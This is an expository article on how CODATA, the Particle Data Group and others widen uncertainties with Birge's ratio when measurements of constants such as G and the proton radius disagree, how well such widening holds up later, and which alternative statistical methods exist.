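Before choosing a factor, CODATA decides which data to use and whether they need correcting. Seven of the sixteen values of G differ from those first published, because the experimenters sent in corrections or CODATA made its own. A correction can remove the cause of a disagreement, whereas widening the uncertainties only allows for it.

CODATA sometimes replaces an old result with a new one. In 2020 the Paris group published a new rubidium measurement, made with better apparatus that revealed systematic effects nobody had recognised in its 2011 experiment. The new value was lower by about three parts in a billion, more than twice the older result's stated uncertainty. Nobody could correct the old result, and its uncertainty was more than eight times that of the new one, so CODATA replaced it. The replacement was the main reason the recommended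 value of α moved by 4.5 times its previous uncertainty. CODATA also replaces results that raise no such doubts. It dropped a 2016 measurement of one hydrogen frequency because the same laboratory had published a value that agreed with it and was 23 times as precise.

CODATA may also widen the uncertainty of a single result when it has a specific reason to doubt that result. In one experiment on the magnetic properties of hydrogen molecules, the experimenters' fitted curves visibly disagreed with their data, so Mohr and colleagues multiplied that result's uncertainty by 4. They knew which result was doubtful, so they did not need to widen the uncertainties of a whole group.

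The compilers at CODATA left some data out altogether. In 2018 they used estimates of the proton's radius from experiments that scatter electrons off it. They omitted these estimates for 2022 because physicists do not agree on how to analyse the data, and different methods can give significantly different radii. A wider error bar would have been a poor remedy for a disagreement about analysis. The estimates from muonic atoms were also more than ten times as precise as those from scattering.

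CODATA also based its recommended value for the muon's magnetism on experiment alone, omitting the theoretical prediction, which at the time differed from experiment by 4.2 standard uncertainties. Mohr and colleagues explain that the discrepancy was long-standing and might come from physics beyond the standard model, the accepted theory of particles. Averaging theory and experiment with widened uncertainties would have obscured a discrepancy that physicists wanted to investigate, and the average might have matched neither the theory nor the real particle.

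### The Particle Data Group's scale factor

PDG works on a much larger scale. The 2024 edition of its review added 2,717 measurements to nearly 47,000 from earlier editions. For each quantity that it averages, PDG calculates χ²/(N − 1), where N is the number of experiments, and follows one of three courses:

- If the ratio is 1 or less and the data have no known problems, it accepts the weighted mean and its uncertainty.
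- If the ratio is above 1, but not greatly, it multiplies the uncertainty of the mean by the square root of the ratio. PDG calls this the scale factor, S, and it is the same as R.
- If the ratio is very large, it may decline to use the average. Alternatively, it may publish the average with an educated guess at the uncertainty that allows for known problems.

The rules do not define "very large", so PDG's compilers use judgement in the worst cases. Sometimes they consider none of the measurements entirely reliable. For many baryon resonances, which are short-lived relatives of the proton and neutron, different analyses of the same data give different masses. PDG then quotes a range that probably includes the true mass and does not average the results.

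When PDG calculates S, it leaves out imprecise results, meaning any experiment whose uncertainty is more than 3√N times the unwidened uncertainty of the mean. Suppose a fourth laboratory, D, reported 103 with an uncertainty of 20. The mean would hardly change, but dividing χ² by 3 instead of 2 would reduce R from 1.94 to 1.59. The disagreement between A, B and C would look less serious, even though we can't learn anything about it from a result as imprecise as D's. The cutoff here is about 8, so PDG would leave D out and S would stay at 1.94.

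Imprecise results can also make R too small in real data. For the sixteen values of G, the cutoff is about 0.00045, which excludes five results. The scale factor for the other eleven is about 4.2, compared with an R of 3.6 for all sixteen and CODATA's factor of 3.9. PDG often drops imprecise measurements from its averages; in its words, "new, precise data chase out old, imprecise data."

PDG ensures that S never changes a published value. S cannot change the value when only one quantity is involved, but when PDG fits several related quantities together, it may need different factors for different measurements, which would alter their relative weights. PDG therefore repeats the fit with scaled uncertainties and reports the new uncertainties with the values from the original fit. CODATA takes its recommended values from the final fit, which uses the enlarged uncertainties, so its choice of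 factors can affect the values as well as their uncertainties.

Like CODATA, PDG selects data before averaging them. It may exclude a measurement that has been superseded by a later one, has no stated error, rests on questionable assumptions, or is not independent of other results. It may also exclude a result that clearly conflicts with others that seem more reliable, though it admits that its criterion for reliability is sometimes "quite subjective". PDG cites Taylor's conclusion that the choice of data matters more than the choice of averaging procedure. Taylor also found that the main body of data, not just an outlier, is wrong often enough for compilers to take the possibility seriously.

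Readers can check these judgements because the detailed listings separate the measurements PDG used from those it did not, often with an explanation. The listings also show whether a value is a weighted average, a fit, or an estimate based on the range of the data. When at least three sufficiently precise experiments remain and their χ² is more than 1.25 times its expected value, PDG adds a graph that shows whether one result stands apart or the data split into groups. PDG regards a large S as a warning that experiments cannot yet determine the quantity precisely. Readers who disagree with its choice of data can calculate a different average.

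### Two smaller compilations

Some smaller compilations also use Birge's rule. *88Sr Reference Data* (Pucher, Kristensen and Kroeze, 2026) collects measurements of strontium-88, an atom used in clocks and quantum computers. The same three people compiled *171Yb Reference Data*, and in both compilations they print R beside each mean whose uncertainty they have widened. CODATA's main table of recommended values, by contrast, gives G as 6.67430(15) without mentioning that the uncertainty was widened by a factor of 3.9. Readers have to look in the accompanying report for that factor.

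Eleven papers report the strength of the interaction between the nucleus and the electrons in a particular excited state of ytterbium. One result dominates the weighted mean, and other physicists later questioned its accuracy. Without that result, the mean is −212.2 MHz with a widened uncertainty of 0.4 MHz, but R is still 1.8, which shows that the remaining measurements also disagree with one another.

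## Do widened error bars turn out to be the right size?

A widened uncertainty is a prediction of how far a value is likely to be from the truth. If a much better measurement is made years later, the difference between the old value and the new one is a good estimate of the old value's error. Physicists can check such predictions by collecting many of these errors and seeing whether they are as large as the old uncertainties implied.

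### How to check an uncertainty afterwards

The first step is to divide each error by its stated uncertainty. If the uncertainties are right and the errors are normally distributed, 32% of these ratios will exceed 1 in size, 4.6% will exceed 2 and 0.27% will exceed 3. Larger shares mean the uncertainties were too small, and smaller shares mean they were too large. If the later value is also uncertain, the divisor has to be the square root of the sum of the two squared uncertainties.

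*Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* recommends testing whether the variance of the ratios is 1, which doesn't depend on the normal distribution. It links this variance to the Birge ratio, R, since R² is also an average of squared ratios. But R is calculated from distances to the mean of the same results, while the later check uses distances to a value determined separately. Suppose ten results are all about three standard uncertainties too high. They agree with one another, so R is small, and so is the variance of their ratios. The problem shows up only in the average ratio, which is about 3 when it should be near 0.

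Where no better value exists, an analyst can compare the results in pairs and divide each difference by its standard uncertainty. When all the results have the same uncertainty, the average of the squares of these ratios over all pairs is exactly R². The pairs also show whether the excess scatter comes from many modest disagreements or a few very large ones, which can't be determined from R alone.

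An analyst needs about 200 cases to have an 80% chance of noticing that 95% intervals contain the truth only 90% of the time, and more than 2,000 to have the same chance of noticing a shortfall of one percentage point. Uncertainties can also look right on average while being too small in one part of the data and too large in another, so the test is worth repeating on subsets.

With few results, widened intervals can contain the true value less often than they should, even when Birge's model is right. An interval of two widened uncertainties on either side of the mean should contain it about 95% of the time. If the rule is always applied, the interval does so only 70% of the time for two results, 82% for three, 88% for five and 93% for eleven.

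### Old values against new ones

In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (2012, first published in 1986) examined the history of constants such as the speed of light. They introduced a "surprise index", the share of new results that differ from the old result by more than 2.3 times its standard uncertainty. The index would be 2% if the uncertainties were correct. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, report that it was between about 10% and 40% for physical measurements.

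The 2% benchmark is fair only if the new values are much more precise than the old ones. If they were only equally precise, correct uncertainties would produce an index of about 10%, which is the bottom of the observed range. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, describes the new values in this work as much more accurate, so most of the excess over 2% seems real.

Shlyakhter extended the comparison to the masses and lifetimes of particles, the magnetism and lifetimes of excited nuclei, and the scattering of neutrons. He counted a new result only if its stated uncertainty was at most a quarter of the old result's, and he left out errors of more than ten stated uncertainties to exclude most blunders. Large errors were still far more common than the normal distribution predicts, and the pattern was similar in all three sets of data.

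Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe these errors with a model in which each stated uncertainty is too small by its own random factor. With the model's setting for physical measurements, about 25% of errors exceed two stated uncertainties and about 10% exceed three. An interval has to extend nearly four stated uncertainties in each direction to contain the truth 95% of the time.

Shlyakhter therefore proposed multiplying new uncertainties by a default safety factor based on a field's past errors. For 95% intervals on physical measurements, the model implies a factor of about 2. Unlike R, this factor is available when there is only one result. Using it assumes that today's experimenters are as overconfident as earlier ones, and the history of neutron lifetime measurements gives some support for this. Successive measurements came closer to the value accepted in 1990, but their errors did not shrink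 relative to their stated uncertainties, and many were more than twice the stated uncertainty.

Measurements of the speed of light show how a rule based on scatter can fail. In 1941, Birge averaged eight results and, separately, five older ones. The older five averaged 299,873 km/s, which was almost 100 km/s above the average of the newer eight and about 80 km/s too high. Birge described the older five as "entirely consistent among themselves" (quoted by Bokulich and Bocchi), so R would have given no reason to widen the error bar on their average substantially.

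### Disagreements in 41,000 measurements

The largest survey, Bailey's *Not Normal* (2016), covers about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Each quantity had at least five measurements that were as independent as Bailey could establish. The medical data came from Cochrane reviews, which pool clinical trials, and the particle data from PDG's listings. The survey also included nuclear physics and comparisons in which many laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer. Bailey compared every pair of results for each quantity, weighting the pairs so that quantities with many measurements would not dominate. A small extra set covered seven physical constants, including G and the speed of light.

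| Share of pairs that differ by more than | 1 u | 2 u | 3 u | 5 u | 10 u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlaboratory comparisons | 58% | 35% | 23% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Particle physics | 41% | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Medicine | 47% | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Physical constants | 42% | 22% | 14% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Correct, normal uncertainties | 32% | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% | almost 0 |

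Here u is the standard uncertainty of the difference. In Bailey's figures for physics and medicine, more than half of the pairs agree to within one u, so the typical stated uncertainty is not wildly wrong. This is better agreement than Youden described in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, where he complained that two laboratories' values almost always differed by a large multiple of their estimated errors. The problem is how often large disagreements occur. In nuclear physics, one pair in 30 differs by more than five u, whereas chance would produce one in nearly two million.

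Bailey considered several explanations that would make these figures less worrying. Leaving out results from before 2000 did not shrink the tails for most of the data. Quantities with at least ten measurements did no better than the rest. Selective publication cannot account for the tails because, if errors were normal, millions of studies would have to go unpublished for each false five-sigma result. Physics results published close together in time agree better than those published far apart, so independent measurements would probably disagree even more.

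Careful work helps in some fields. Results from six leading national laboratories had tails much closer to normal for standards of length, mass and electricity, but heavy tails for substances such as mercury in salmon.

These findings conflict with the assumption behind scaling every uncertainty by the same factor, because in Bailey's data a few results are badly wrong and most are about as accurate as claimed. Doubling the uncertainties in the nuclear data would make them too large for ordinary results and far too small for the worst ones. Only 16% of pairs would then differ by more than one standard uncertainty, half the correct share. About 5% would differ by more than two, which is almost exactly right, but 0.9% would still differ by more than five, thousands of times too many.

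Birge's rule does better than a blanket doubling because it calculates a separate factor for each quantity and mostly leaves the error bars in consistent sets unchanged. Within each set, though, it has the same weakness. Bailey found that the data were best fit by Student's t distributions, which resemble the normal distribution but have heavier tails. For the interlaboratory comparisons and the physical constants, the tails were so heavy that the fitted distributions have no finite variance, so there is no fixed common factor for R to estimate. R would not converge with more data, because another extreme result would eventually raise it.

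According to Bailey, the tails arise because experimenters look for faults when their own checks disagree by more than expected, and publish once the checks agree. This process is more likely to catch large errors than small ones, but a few large ones survive because a laboratory can make only a few independent checks. In one comparison of radioactivity in water, a laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram. Bailey calls this an obvious mistake and thinks the tiny relative uncertainty should have looked suspicious.

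### Testing widened averages directly

Shlyakhter and Bailey studied individual results, not averages whose error bars a compiler had widened. A direct test would take old averages with an R above 1, find later values that were much more precise and did not reuse the old data, and count how often the widened intervals contained the later values. It would then repeat the count without the widening. PDG's old editions would suit this test because they cover far more quantities than CODATA does. There is strong evidence that stated uncertainties are often too small, but without such a test, the evidence that Birge's factor makes them the right size is much weaker.

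Successive CODATA values of G allow a rough check for one constant. In units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², the value rose by 0.00046, from 6.67384(80) in 2010 to 6.67430(15) in 2022.

| Factor applied to the 2010 data | Resulting uncertainty | Shift divided by that uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00006 | 8 |
| Birge ratio, 4.6 | 0.00026 | 1.8 |
| CODATA's usual limit, 5.4 | 0.00031 | 1.5 |
| The factor CODATA used, 14 | 0.00080 | 0.6 |

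Widening the error bars by any of the three factors would have been far better than leaving them alone. The comparison can't show which factor was best, because a single shift could easily be large or small by chance. It also makes all three look better than it should, because the 2022 average still includes the eleven experiments behind the 2010 average, some of them corrected, and an error common to those experiments would affect both values.

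The fine-structure constant, α, has a worse record. Bailey notes that its recommended value changed by 6.5 standard uncertainties between 2006 and 2010, because of a mistake in a theoretical calculation used to derive it from an experiment. When results share such a mistake, the scatter among them does not reveal it. The recommended value changed again in 2022, by 4.5 times its previous uncertainty.

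### What corrections to G changed

Merkatas and colleagues trace how seven of the sixteen values of G in the current average came to differ from those first published.

| Experiment | First published | Corrected | Change divided by original u | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 1982 | 6.6726(5) | 6.67248(43) | −0.2 | Imperfect elasticity of the fibre |
| Los Alamos, 1997 | 6.6740(7) | 6.67398(70) | 0.0 | Uncertainty in the elasticity correction |
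| Washington, 2000 | 6.674215(92) | 6.674255(92) | +0.4 | A mass at the top of the fibre |
| HUST, 1999 and 2005 | 6.6699(7) | 6.67222(87) | +3.3 | Displaced air, uneven density and fibre elasticity |
| JILA, 2010 | 6.67234(14) | 6.67260(25) | +1.9 | Two miscalculated effects of a rotating pendulum bob |
| BIPM, 2014 | 6.67545(18) | 6.67554(16) | +0.5 | A density correction applied twice |
| UC Irvine, 2014 | 6.67433(13) | 6.67435(13) | +0.2 | A different way of averaging three results |

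JILA's experiment used a laser to measure how far hanging masses moved. The wires supporting each mass stretched unequally, so the mass rotated slightly as it moved, and it rotated differently during calibration than during the measurement. If the laser beam was off centre, the rotation also looked like a change in length. The experimenters had miscalculated both effects, which partly cancelled. Correcting them raised the value by 0.00026 and the uncertainty from 0.00014 to 0.00025.

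The larger uncertainty cut JILA's weight in the average to less than a third of what it had been. Widening every error bar by the same factor would have left that weight unchanged. But the correction closed only 13% of the gap between JILA's value and today's recommended value, and most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

Removing the duplicated correction raised the BIPM value, which was already among the highest, and so increased the disagreement. Three of the seven corrections moved a result towards the present recommended value, and four moved it away. Correcting mistakes makes individual results more accurate, but so far it hasn't made the values of G agree.

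New experiments could reduce the uncertainty of G, though slowly. Rothleitner and Schlamminger envisaged 13 further results. If these were about as precise as the existing ones, they would lower both R and the uncertainty before widening, cutting the Birge-widened uncertainty nearly in half in perhaps 30 years. Merkatas and colleagues also quote the physicist Clive Speake, who doubts that the experiments will ever agree to within 10 parts per million because of "a multitude of subtle problems".

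### The radius of the proton

Widening error bars can make a disagreement look smaller without explaining it, as with the proton's radius. Mohr and colleagues obtained 0.8529(43) femtometres from ordinary atoms and 0.84060(66) femtometres from muonic ones. Even after CODATA's 1.7-fold widening, these values remain 2.8 standard uncertainties apart. The corresponding values for the deuteron, the nucleus of deuterium, differ by the same amount in the same direction.

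With the stated uncertainties, the gap would have been about 4.8 standard uncertainties, which many physicists would find very hard to attribute to chance. Nobody had found an error that explained the gap.

The recommended radius has an uncertainty of about 0.0006 femtometres, slightly less than that of the muonic data alone, because in a weighted fit even discordant data reduce the uncertainty. Applying Birge's rule to the two radii would have given about 0.0018 femtometres. Mohr and colleagues discuss the discrepancy and write that the puzzle "is not yet over", but someone who looks up only the recommended value won't learn of the dispute.

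### Safety and precision

Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, calls the choice of whether to widen error bars a dilemma of safety versus precision. A compiler who favours safety widens the uncertainties so that later work is less likely to contradict the published value, while one who favours precision keeps them narrow so that disagreements stand out.

Bokulich and Bocchi trace the argument for precision to E. Richard Cohen and Jesse DuMond, who took over Birge's work on the constants. Cohen and DuMond wrote in 1965 that the main purpose of re-evaluating constants must be to look for discrepancies and find the errors that cause them. On this view, wide uncertainties make measurements less useful for detecting mistakes. A new value of G that differed from the recommended one by 0.0003 would be two standard uncertainties away if the uncertainty were widened, but more than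 seven if it were not. Many people would recheck their apparatus only in the second case.

This is a good reason to keep publishing the stated uncertainties, but it doesn't justify giving users of G an uncertainty of 0.00004 when experiments disagree by far more. People calculating with G today can't wait for the experimenters to find their mistakes, which may take years. In 1996 a team at PTB, Germany's national measurement institute, reported a value of G that was 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted one. It took eight years to trace the error to a wrong assumption about an electrical component. In another case, NIST obtained a discordant value of the Planck constant, and a new team checked every component of the experiment but never found the cause.

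There is also little evidence that widening error bars stops people from looking for mistakes. The JILA group sent CODATA its correction in 2018, eight years after CODATA had multiplied the uncertainties of all the G results by 14. We can't tell from this whether the group would have found the mistakes sooner if the published uncertainty had been narrower.

The risk of delay is greatest when a compiler publishes only the widened figure, because readers then cannot tell whether the quantity is hard to measure or its measurements conflict. Publishing the original uncertainties and R beside it largely avoids this. For years, several nuclear half-lives that NIST had measured disagreed with other laboratories' values. Widening the error bars would not have been enough, because the cause turned out to be that a ring used to position the samples had been slowly slipping for 35 years.

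## What are the alternatives to multiplying every error bar by the same factor?

Under Birge's rule, the missing error is proportional to the stated error, so a laboratory that claimed an uncertainty of 4 has twice as much added to it as one that claimed 2. Other methods add the same amount to every uncertainty, or add more for results that fit badly, and they can change the average as well as its uncertainty. Choosing among these methods means guessing why the results disagree. *Alternative Analyses of Measurements of the Planck Constant* (Toman, 2012) criticizes the model behind the Birge ratio and proposes alternatives with less restrictive assumptions about the cause of the disagreement.

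### Adding the same variance to every result

A random-effects model treats each measured value as the sum of the true value, an error with the standard uncertainty u that the laboratory stated, and a laboratory effect. The laboratory effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ, the same for every laboratory. The variance of a result is therefore u² + τ². Statisticians call τ the dark uncertainty because it shows only when someone compares independent results.

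The laboratory effect may be an unrecognised bias or a real difference in what the laboratories measured. *Combining inconsistent data* (2007) shows that the ordinary weighted mean follows from assuming that every observer's bias is exactly zero. The random-effects model assumes only that the biases average to zero.

Medical researchers usually estimate τ² by a method named after the statisticians Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird:

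1. Calculate the weighted mean and χ² from the stated uncertainties, with weights w = 1/u².
2. Subtract n − 1 from χ². If the result is negative, set τ² to zero and keep the ordinary weighted mean.
3. Divide the excess by C = Σw − Σw²/Σw. The quotient is τ².
4. Calculate the weighted mean again with weights of 1/(u² + τ²).

The third step works because laboratory effects with variance τ² raise the expected χ² by exactly τ²C. For Laboratories A, B and C, which reported 100, 104 and 112, χ² exceeds n − 1 by 5.56 and C is 0.333, so τ² is 5.56/0.333 = 16.7 and τ is 4.1.

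| | Stated u | u after Birge's rule | Share of weight | u with random effects | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3.89 | 44% | 4.55 | 38% |
| B | 2 | 3.89 | 44% | 4.55 | 38% |
| C | 4 | 7.77 | 11% | 5.72 | 24% |
| Weighted mean | | 103.1 ± 2.6 | | 104.4 ± 2.8 | |

C's stated variance is four times A's, but only 1.6 times A's once 16.7 is added to both. C's share of the weight more than doubles, and the mean moves towards C's result. As τ increases, the weights become more equal and the mean approaches a simple average.

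If all the stated uncertainties are equal, the random-effects method and Birge's rule give the same mean and the same uncertainty, since u² + τ² then equals R²u². They differ only when some laboratories claim more precision than others, so the choice between them depends on whether those claims are believable. Random effects reduce the influence of a laboratory that overstates its precision, but they also raise the influence of less precise experiments, which makes the average worse if those experiments are also more biased.

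### Bayesian versions of Birge's rule

Birge's rule multiplies the uncertainties by R as if R were the true factor, but a handful of results gives only a rough estimate of that factor. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown factor λ before seeing the data, and then averages over the values of λ that remain plausible afterwards. *On the adjustment of inconsistent data using the Birge ratio* (Bodnar and Elster, 2014) derives a modified Birge adjustment this way.

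With the usual prior, which gives equal probability to equal ratios of λ, the true value follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, centred on the weighted mean and with the uncertainty from Birge's rule as its scale. For Laboratories A, B and C, the 95% interval runs from 92 to 114, while two widened uncertainties on either side of the mean would give only 98 to 108. If Birge's model is right and the compiler always applies the rule, the t interval contains the true value 95% of the time for any number of results, whereas the interval from plain widening contains it less often than that when there are few results.

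For n results, the standard deviation of the t distribution is √((n − 1)/(n − 3)) times Birge's uncertainty. This factor is 1.73 for four results and 1.07 for sixteen. For three or fewer, the standard deviation is infinite, so a compiler should quote an interval instead.

### Multiplying or adding?

An analyst can also use Bayesian methods to compare the models, by calculating the probability of the observed data under each one, averaged over the prior for its unknown quantities. Mana, Massa and Predescu did this for 17 values of the Planck constant in *Model selection in the average of inconsistent data*. The data were nearly 400 times as probable under a model that added a common variance as under one that multiplied the uncertainties by a common factor. They were slightly more probable still under a model that treated the stated uncertainties as lower bounds, with one common upper bound.

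The likely reason is that the eight least precise results all lie within one stated uncertainty of the mean, so they already look consistent. Multiplying their uncertainties by 2.3 makes them much too large, whereas adding a variance that matters only for precise results barely changes them.

Bodnar and Eriksson (2021), in *Bayesian model selection*, found the opposite for G when they compared the two models on its 16 values. The usual priors are too vague for a direct comparison, so they used two of the values at a time to sharpen the priors and compared the models on the other 14. The comparison favored multiplying for 107 of the 120 possible pairs.

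In the G data, the imprecise results are also too far from the weighted mean. Four of the six least precise lie between 2.4 and 4.2 stated uncertainties from it, as one would expect if less precise experiments had missed errors in proportion to their stated uncertainties. This evidence is modest, because the multiplying model with the best factor makes the 16 values only about five times as probable as the adding model does with the best τ. Bodnar and Eriksson also found in simulations that random effects are more robust when the assumed model is wrong, which is a reason for caution about a ratio of five to one.

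Bodnar and Bodnar (2025), in *Theoretical and Practical Aspects of Birge Ratio Method for Adjusting Uncertainty*, extended the multiplying model to studies that measure several outcomes at once. They applied it to ten trials of treatments for high blood pressure, with a separate factor for each of four outcomes. For systolic pressure, the higher number in a blood pressure reading, the standard error of the average effect was 0.51 with this model and 0.87 with a random-effects model fitted by maximum likelihood.

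The smaller standard errors they present as an advantage are better only if the resulting intervals still cover the true value as often as they should. The trials had different patients and treatments, so their true effects may well have differed too, which a random-effects model allows for and a common factor does not. For cardiovascular disease their factor was 0.68, so part of the gain there came from shrinking the stated uncertainties, which CODATA and PDG never do.

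### Different amounts for different results

Like Birge's rule, random effects treat a result near the consensus the same as one far from it. Merkatas and colleagues developed a mixture model to avoid this. It has two or more sizes of dark uncertainty, which they call shades, and each result has some probability of belonging to each. With two shades, the effective variance of a result is

v² = u² + p₁τ₁² + p₂τ₂²,

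where p₁ and p₂ are its two probabilities and add up to 1. The fit estimates G, both shades and all the probabilities together.

For the 16 values of G, the smaller shade was 0.0004 and the larger 0.0011, in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². The 2006 Zurich result, which is close to the consensus, most probably belongs with the smaller shade, and the 2014 BIPM result with the larger. Many others could belong to either. One of the two precise HUST results from 2018 was almost equally likely to belong with each shade, because the model uses distance from the consensus relative to the stated uncertainty, and by that measure the result is fairly discrepant.

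To choose the number of shades, Merkatas and colleagues left out one result at a time and checked how well the other fifteen predicted it. On their scale, where lower is better, a model with no dark uncertainty scored −27, one shade scored −170.8 with an uncertainty of 5, and two shades scored −173.9 with an uncertainty of 8. Including dark uncertainty clearly improves the predictions, but this check gives hardly any reason to prefer two shades to one.

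The model also has many unknowns for so little data. With two shades it has 19 (G, the two shades and a probability for each of the 16 results), so the priors influence the answer a good deal. A compiler with three or four results would learn little from such a model.

### Treating each stated uncertainty as a minimum

Trassinelli and Maxton let every laboratory have its own missing error without sorting the results into groups. They revived a proposal that the physicist Devinderjit Sivia made in 1996. The stated uncertainty u is a lower limit, and the real one could be anything above it, with equal probability for equal ratios. Averaging over all those possibilities replaces the normal distribution of each result with a curve proportional to

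erf(d/(u√2))/d,

where d is the distance between the result and a candidate for the true value, and erf is the error function, which gives the normal probability of an error smaller than d. The analyst multiplies the curves for all the results together and looks for the peak.

This changes how strongly a distant result pulls on the average. In an ordinary weighted mean, the pull is d/u², which grows without limit as d increases. Here, once d is much larger than u, the pull is about 1/d, so it shrinks as d increases. The method in effect treats a result far from all the others as probably mistaken, and nobody has to choose a cutoff.

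For Laboratories A, B and C, the peak is at 102.9, and its curvature corresponds to an uncertainty of about 3.2. This method therefore moves the average slightly away from C, whereas random effects moved it towards C, from 103.1 to 104.4. Random effects assumes that C is no more likely than A or B to have a large laboratory effect, while this method treats C's distance from them as a sign that its uncertainty is too small.

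The data CODATA used for G in 1998 show the benefit. They included the PTB measurement that was later traced to an electrical component. Trassinelli and Maxton applied several methods to the full set:

| Method | G | Uncertainty | Distance from the 2022 value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 6.6827 | 0.0003 | 0.0084 |
| Birge's rule, R = 23.6 | 6.6827 | 0.0063 | 0.0084 |
| Trassinelli and Maxton | 6.6736 | 0.0008 | −0.0007 |
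| CODATA's 1998 value | 6.673 | 0.010 | −0.001 |

Birge's rule made the uncertainty large enough to cover the error but did not correct the average, which the bad measurement had shifted. CODATA excluded that measurement from the average but multiplied the uncertainty by 37 to account for it. Trassinelli and Maxton's method included the measurement and gave a result within one stated uncertainty of today's value, with an uncertainty less than a tenth of CODATA's.

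Even when all the results lie close together, the method gives an uncertainty about √3, or 1.7, times that of the ordinary weighted mean, because it always allows for the stated uncertainties being too small. When Trassinelli and Maxton applied it to particle properties from PDG's listings, using the measurements that PDG had selected, their uncertainties were generally larger than PDG's, by a factor of up to 2.2. The method also needs a computer, though they have published free software for it, and it does not yet handle correlated results.

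### Why the methods disagree about G

| Method | G | Uncertainty | Assumption about the missing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying, maximum likelihood | 6.67429 | 0.00013 | Proportional to the stated uncertainty |
| Random effects, DerSimonian-Laird | 6.67399 | 0.00025 | Same typical size for every result |
| Random effects, restricted maximum likelihood | 6.67389 | 0.00026 | Same typical size for every result |
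| Mixture with two shades | 6.67408 | 0.00024 | One of two typical sizes |
| Trassinelli and Maxton | 6.67424 | 0.00010 | A separate unknown size for each result |

All five rows use the same 16 measurements. The first four rows come from Merkatas and colleagues, and the last gives the peak of the combined curve and the uncertainty from its curvature. The first two averages differ by 0.00030, twice CODATA's uncertainty for G.

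Most of the difference comes from the weights. Under the multiplying model, the two HUST results from 2018 and the University of Washington result have 64% of the weight, and all three lie between 6.6741 and 6.6745. The DerSimonian-Laird estimate of τ is 0.00056, several times the uncertainty of any of the three, so their combined share drops to 26%. The share of the four least precise results rises from under 1% to 10%. Twelve of the sixteen values lie below 6.67429, and the simple average of all sixteen is 6.67377, so any method that evens out the weights lowers the combined estimate.

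The mixture model falls in between because results near the consensus mostly get the smaller shade and keep more of their weight. Trassinelli and Maxton's average stays close to the precise results because five of them are close together and distant results have little influence on it. Its small uncertainty is justified only if that cluster is right.

Adding τ² alone would give a random-effects uncertainty of 0.00016. The published figure is 0.00025 because Merkatas and colleagues also applied the Knapp-Hartung adjustment, which multiplies the uncertainty of the mean by a Birge ratio calculated from the effective uncertainties. That ratio is still about 1.5 for G because DerSimonian and Laird's formula estimates τ from the original weights, which a few precise results dominate.

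The models also differ in how much weight they would give a more precise measurement of G. A new experiment with an uncertainty of 0.00002, about a quarter of the smallest so far, would get 78% of the weight in the multiplying model. In the random-effects model, if τ stayed the same, no new experiment could get more than about 8%, however precise it was. Improving the estimate would then depend on having many independent experiments or on finding the errors that τ represents.

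Merkatas and colleagues think a professional statistician could reasonably choose any of these methods. They calculate that the choice of method alone produces a spread among the estimates in their full comparison equal to 78% of the estimates' typical uncertainty. The uncertainty from any single method does not include this spread.

### Does the Birge test misuse the stated uncertainties?

A compiler usually turns to these methods after a set of results has failed Birge's test. Kacker and colleagues argue that putting u into Birge's formula is a misuse because u covers more than the spread of repeated measurements. They acknowledge that metrologists have long done so as "a rule of thumb" and that comparisons between national institutes almost always rely on this practice.

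Their alternative, called metrological compatibility, takes two results at a time and calculates

ζ = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂² − 2ru₁u₂),

where r is the correlation between the two results, or zero if they are independent. The results are compatible if ζ is no larger than an agreed limit, usually 2. For independent results, ζ² is exactly the R² of the pair, and the 5% threshold of Birge's test is a ζ of 1.96, so the two tests agree almost perfectly.

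Among the three laboratories, ζ is 1.4 for A and B, 1.8 for B and C, and 2.7 for A and C. The conflict is therefore mainly between A and C, which R alone cannot show. However, requiring ζ to be no more than 2 for every pair is a strict test when there are many results. Even if all the uncertainties are correct and equal, the chance that at least one pair exceeds 2 is about 11% with three results and more than 80% with sixteen, which make 120 pairs.

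*A test of measurement results with increased sensitivity to inconsistency* (Willink, 2024) offers a compromise by comparing each result with the weighted mean of all the others. C is 10 above the mean of A and B, or 2.4 times the uncertainty of that difference. Willink finds that a test based on these comparisons detects inconsistency better than the usual chi-squared test.

The rule of thumb is better justified than the phrase suggests. A systematic error may be constant within one laboratory but differ between laboratories with different apparatus, so it adds to the scatter between their results. If u accurately describes what each laboratory knows, independent results should differ by about as much as their uncertainties imply, and R measures whether they do. Kacker and colleagues are right that the exact probabilities are less trustworthy, since a judgement about a correction need not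 follow a normal distribution. Their pairwise test also provides no average or uncertainty for one, so a compiler who finds incompatible results still has to decide how to combine them.

### Matching the method to the cause

Metrologists have not agreed on one procedure. *Guide to the Analysis of CCT Key Comparison Results* (CCT, 2026) limits its advice to comparisons run by the international committee for thermometry, because other committees follow different approaches. It is better for a compiler to choose a procedure based on what they know about the measurements than out of habit.

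Multiplying every error bar by the same factor is appropriate when the laboratories all underestimated their uncertainties in the same way. If they all estimated the uncertainty u from too few readings, or left out the same fraction of their error, each u is too small by roughly the same proportion. With fewer than about ten results, the t interval should replace the plain widened interval.

A random-effects model suits measurements from laboratories that each have a bias unrelated to their stated precision. It also suits a quantity that really differs from case to case, such as a drug's effect on different groups of patients. The value of τ is then a result too, because it describes how much the cases differ. The uncertainty of the average alone would mislead anyone predicting the next case, which could easily lie τ or more from the average.

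When most results are sound and a few are badly wrong, Trassinelli and Maxton's average is the better choice, and Bailey's survey suggests that this is the usual situation in physics. A mixture model can also handle this situation if there are enough results to tell the groups apart. For G, Bodnar and Eriksson found that the multiplying model did modestly better than random effects, but they did not test it against either of these methods, so it may not be the best choice.

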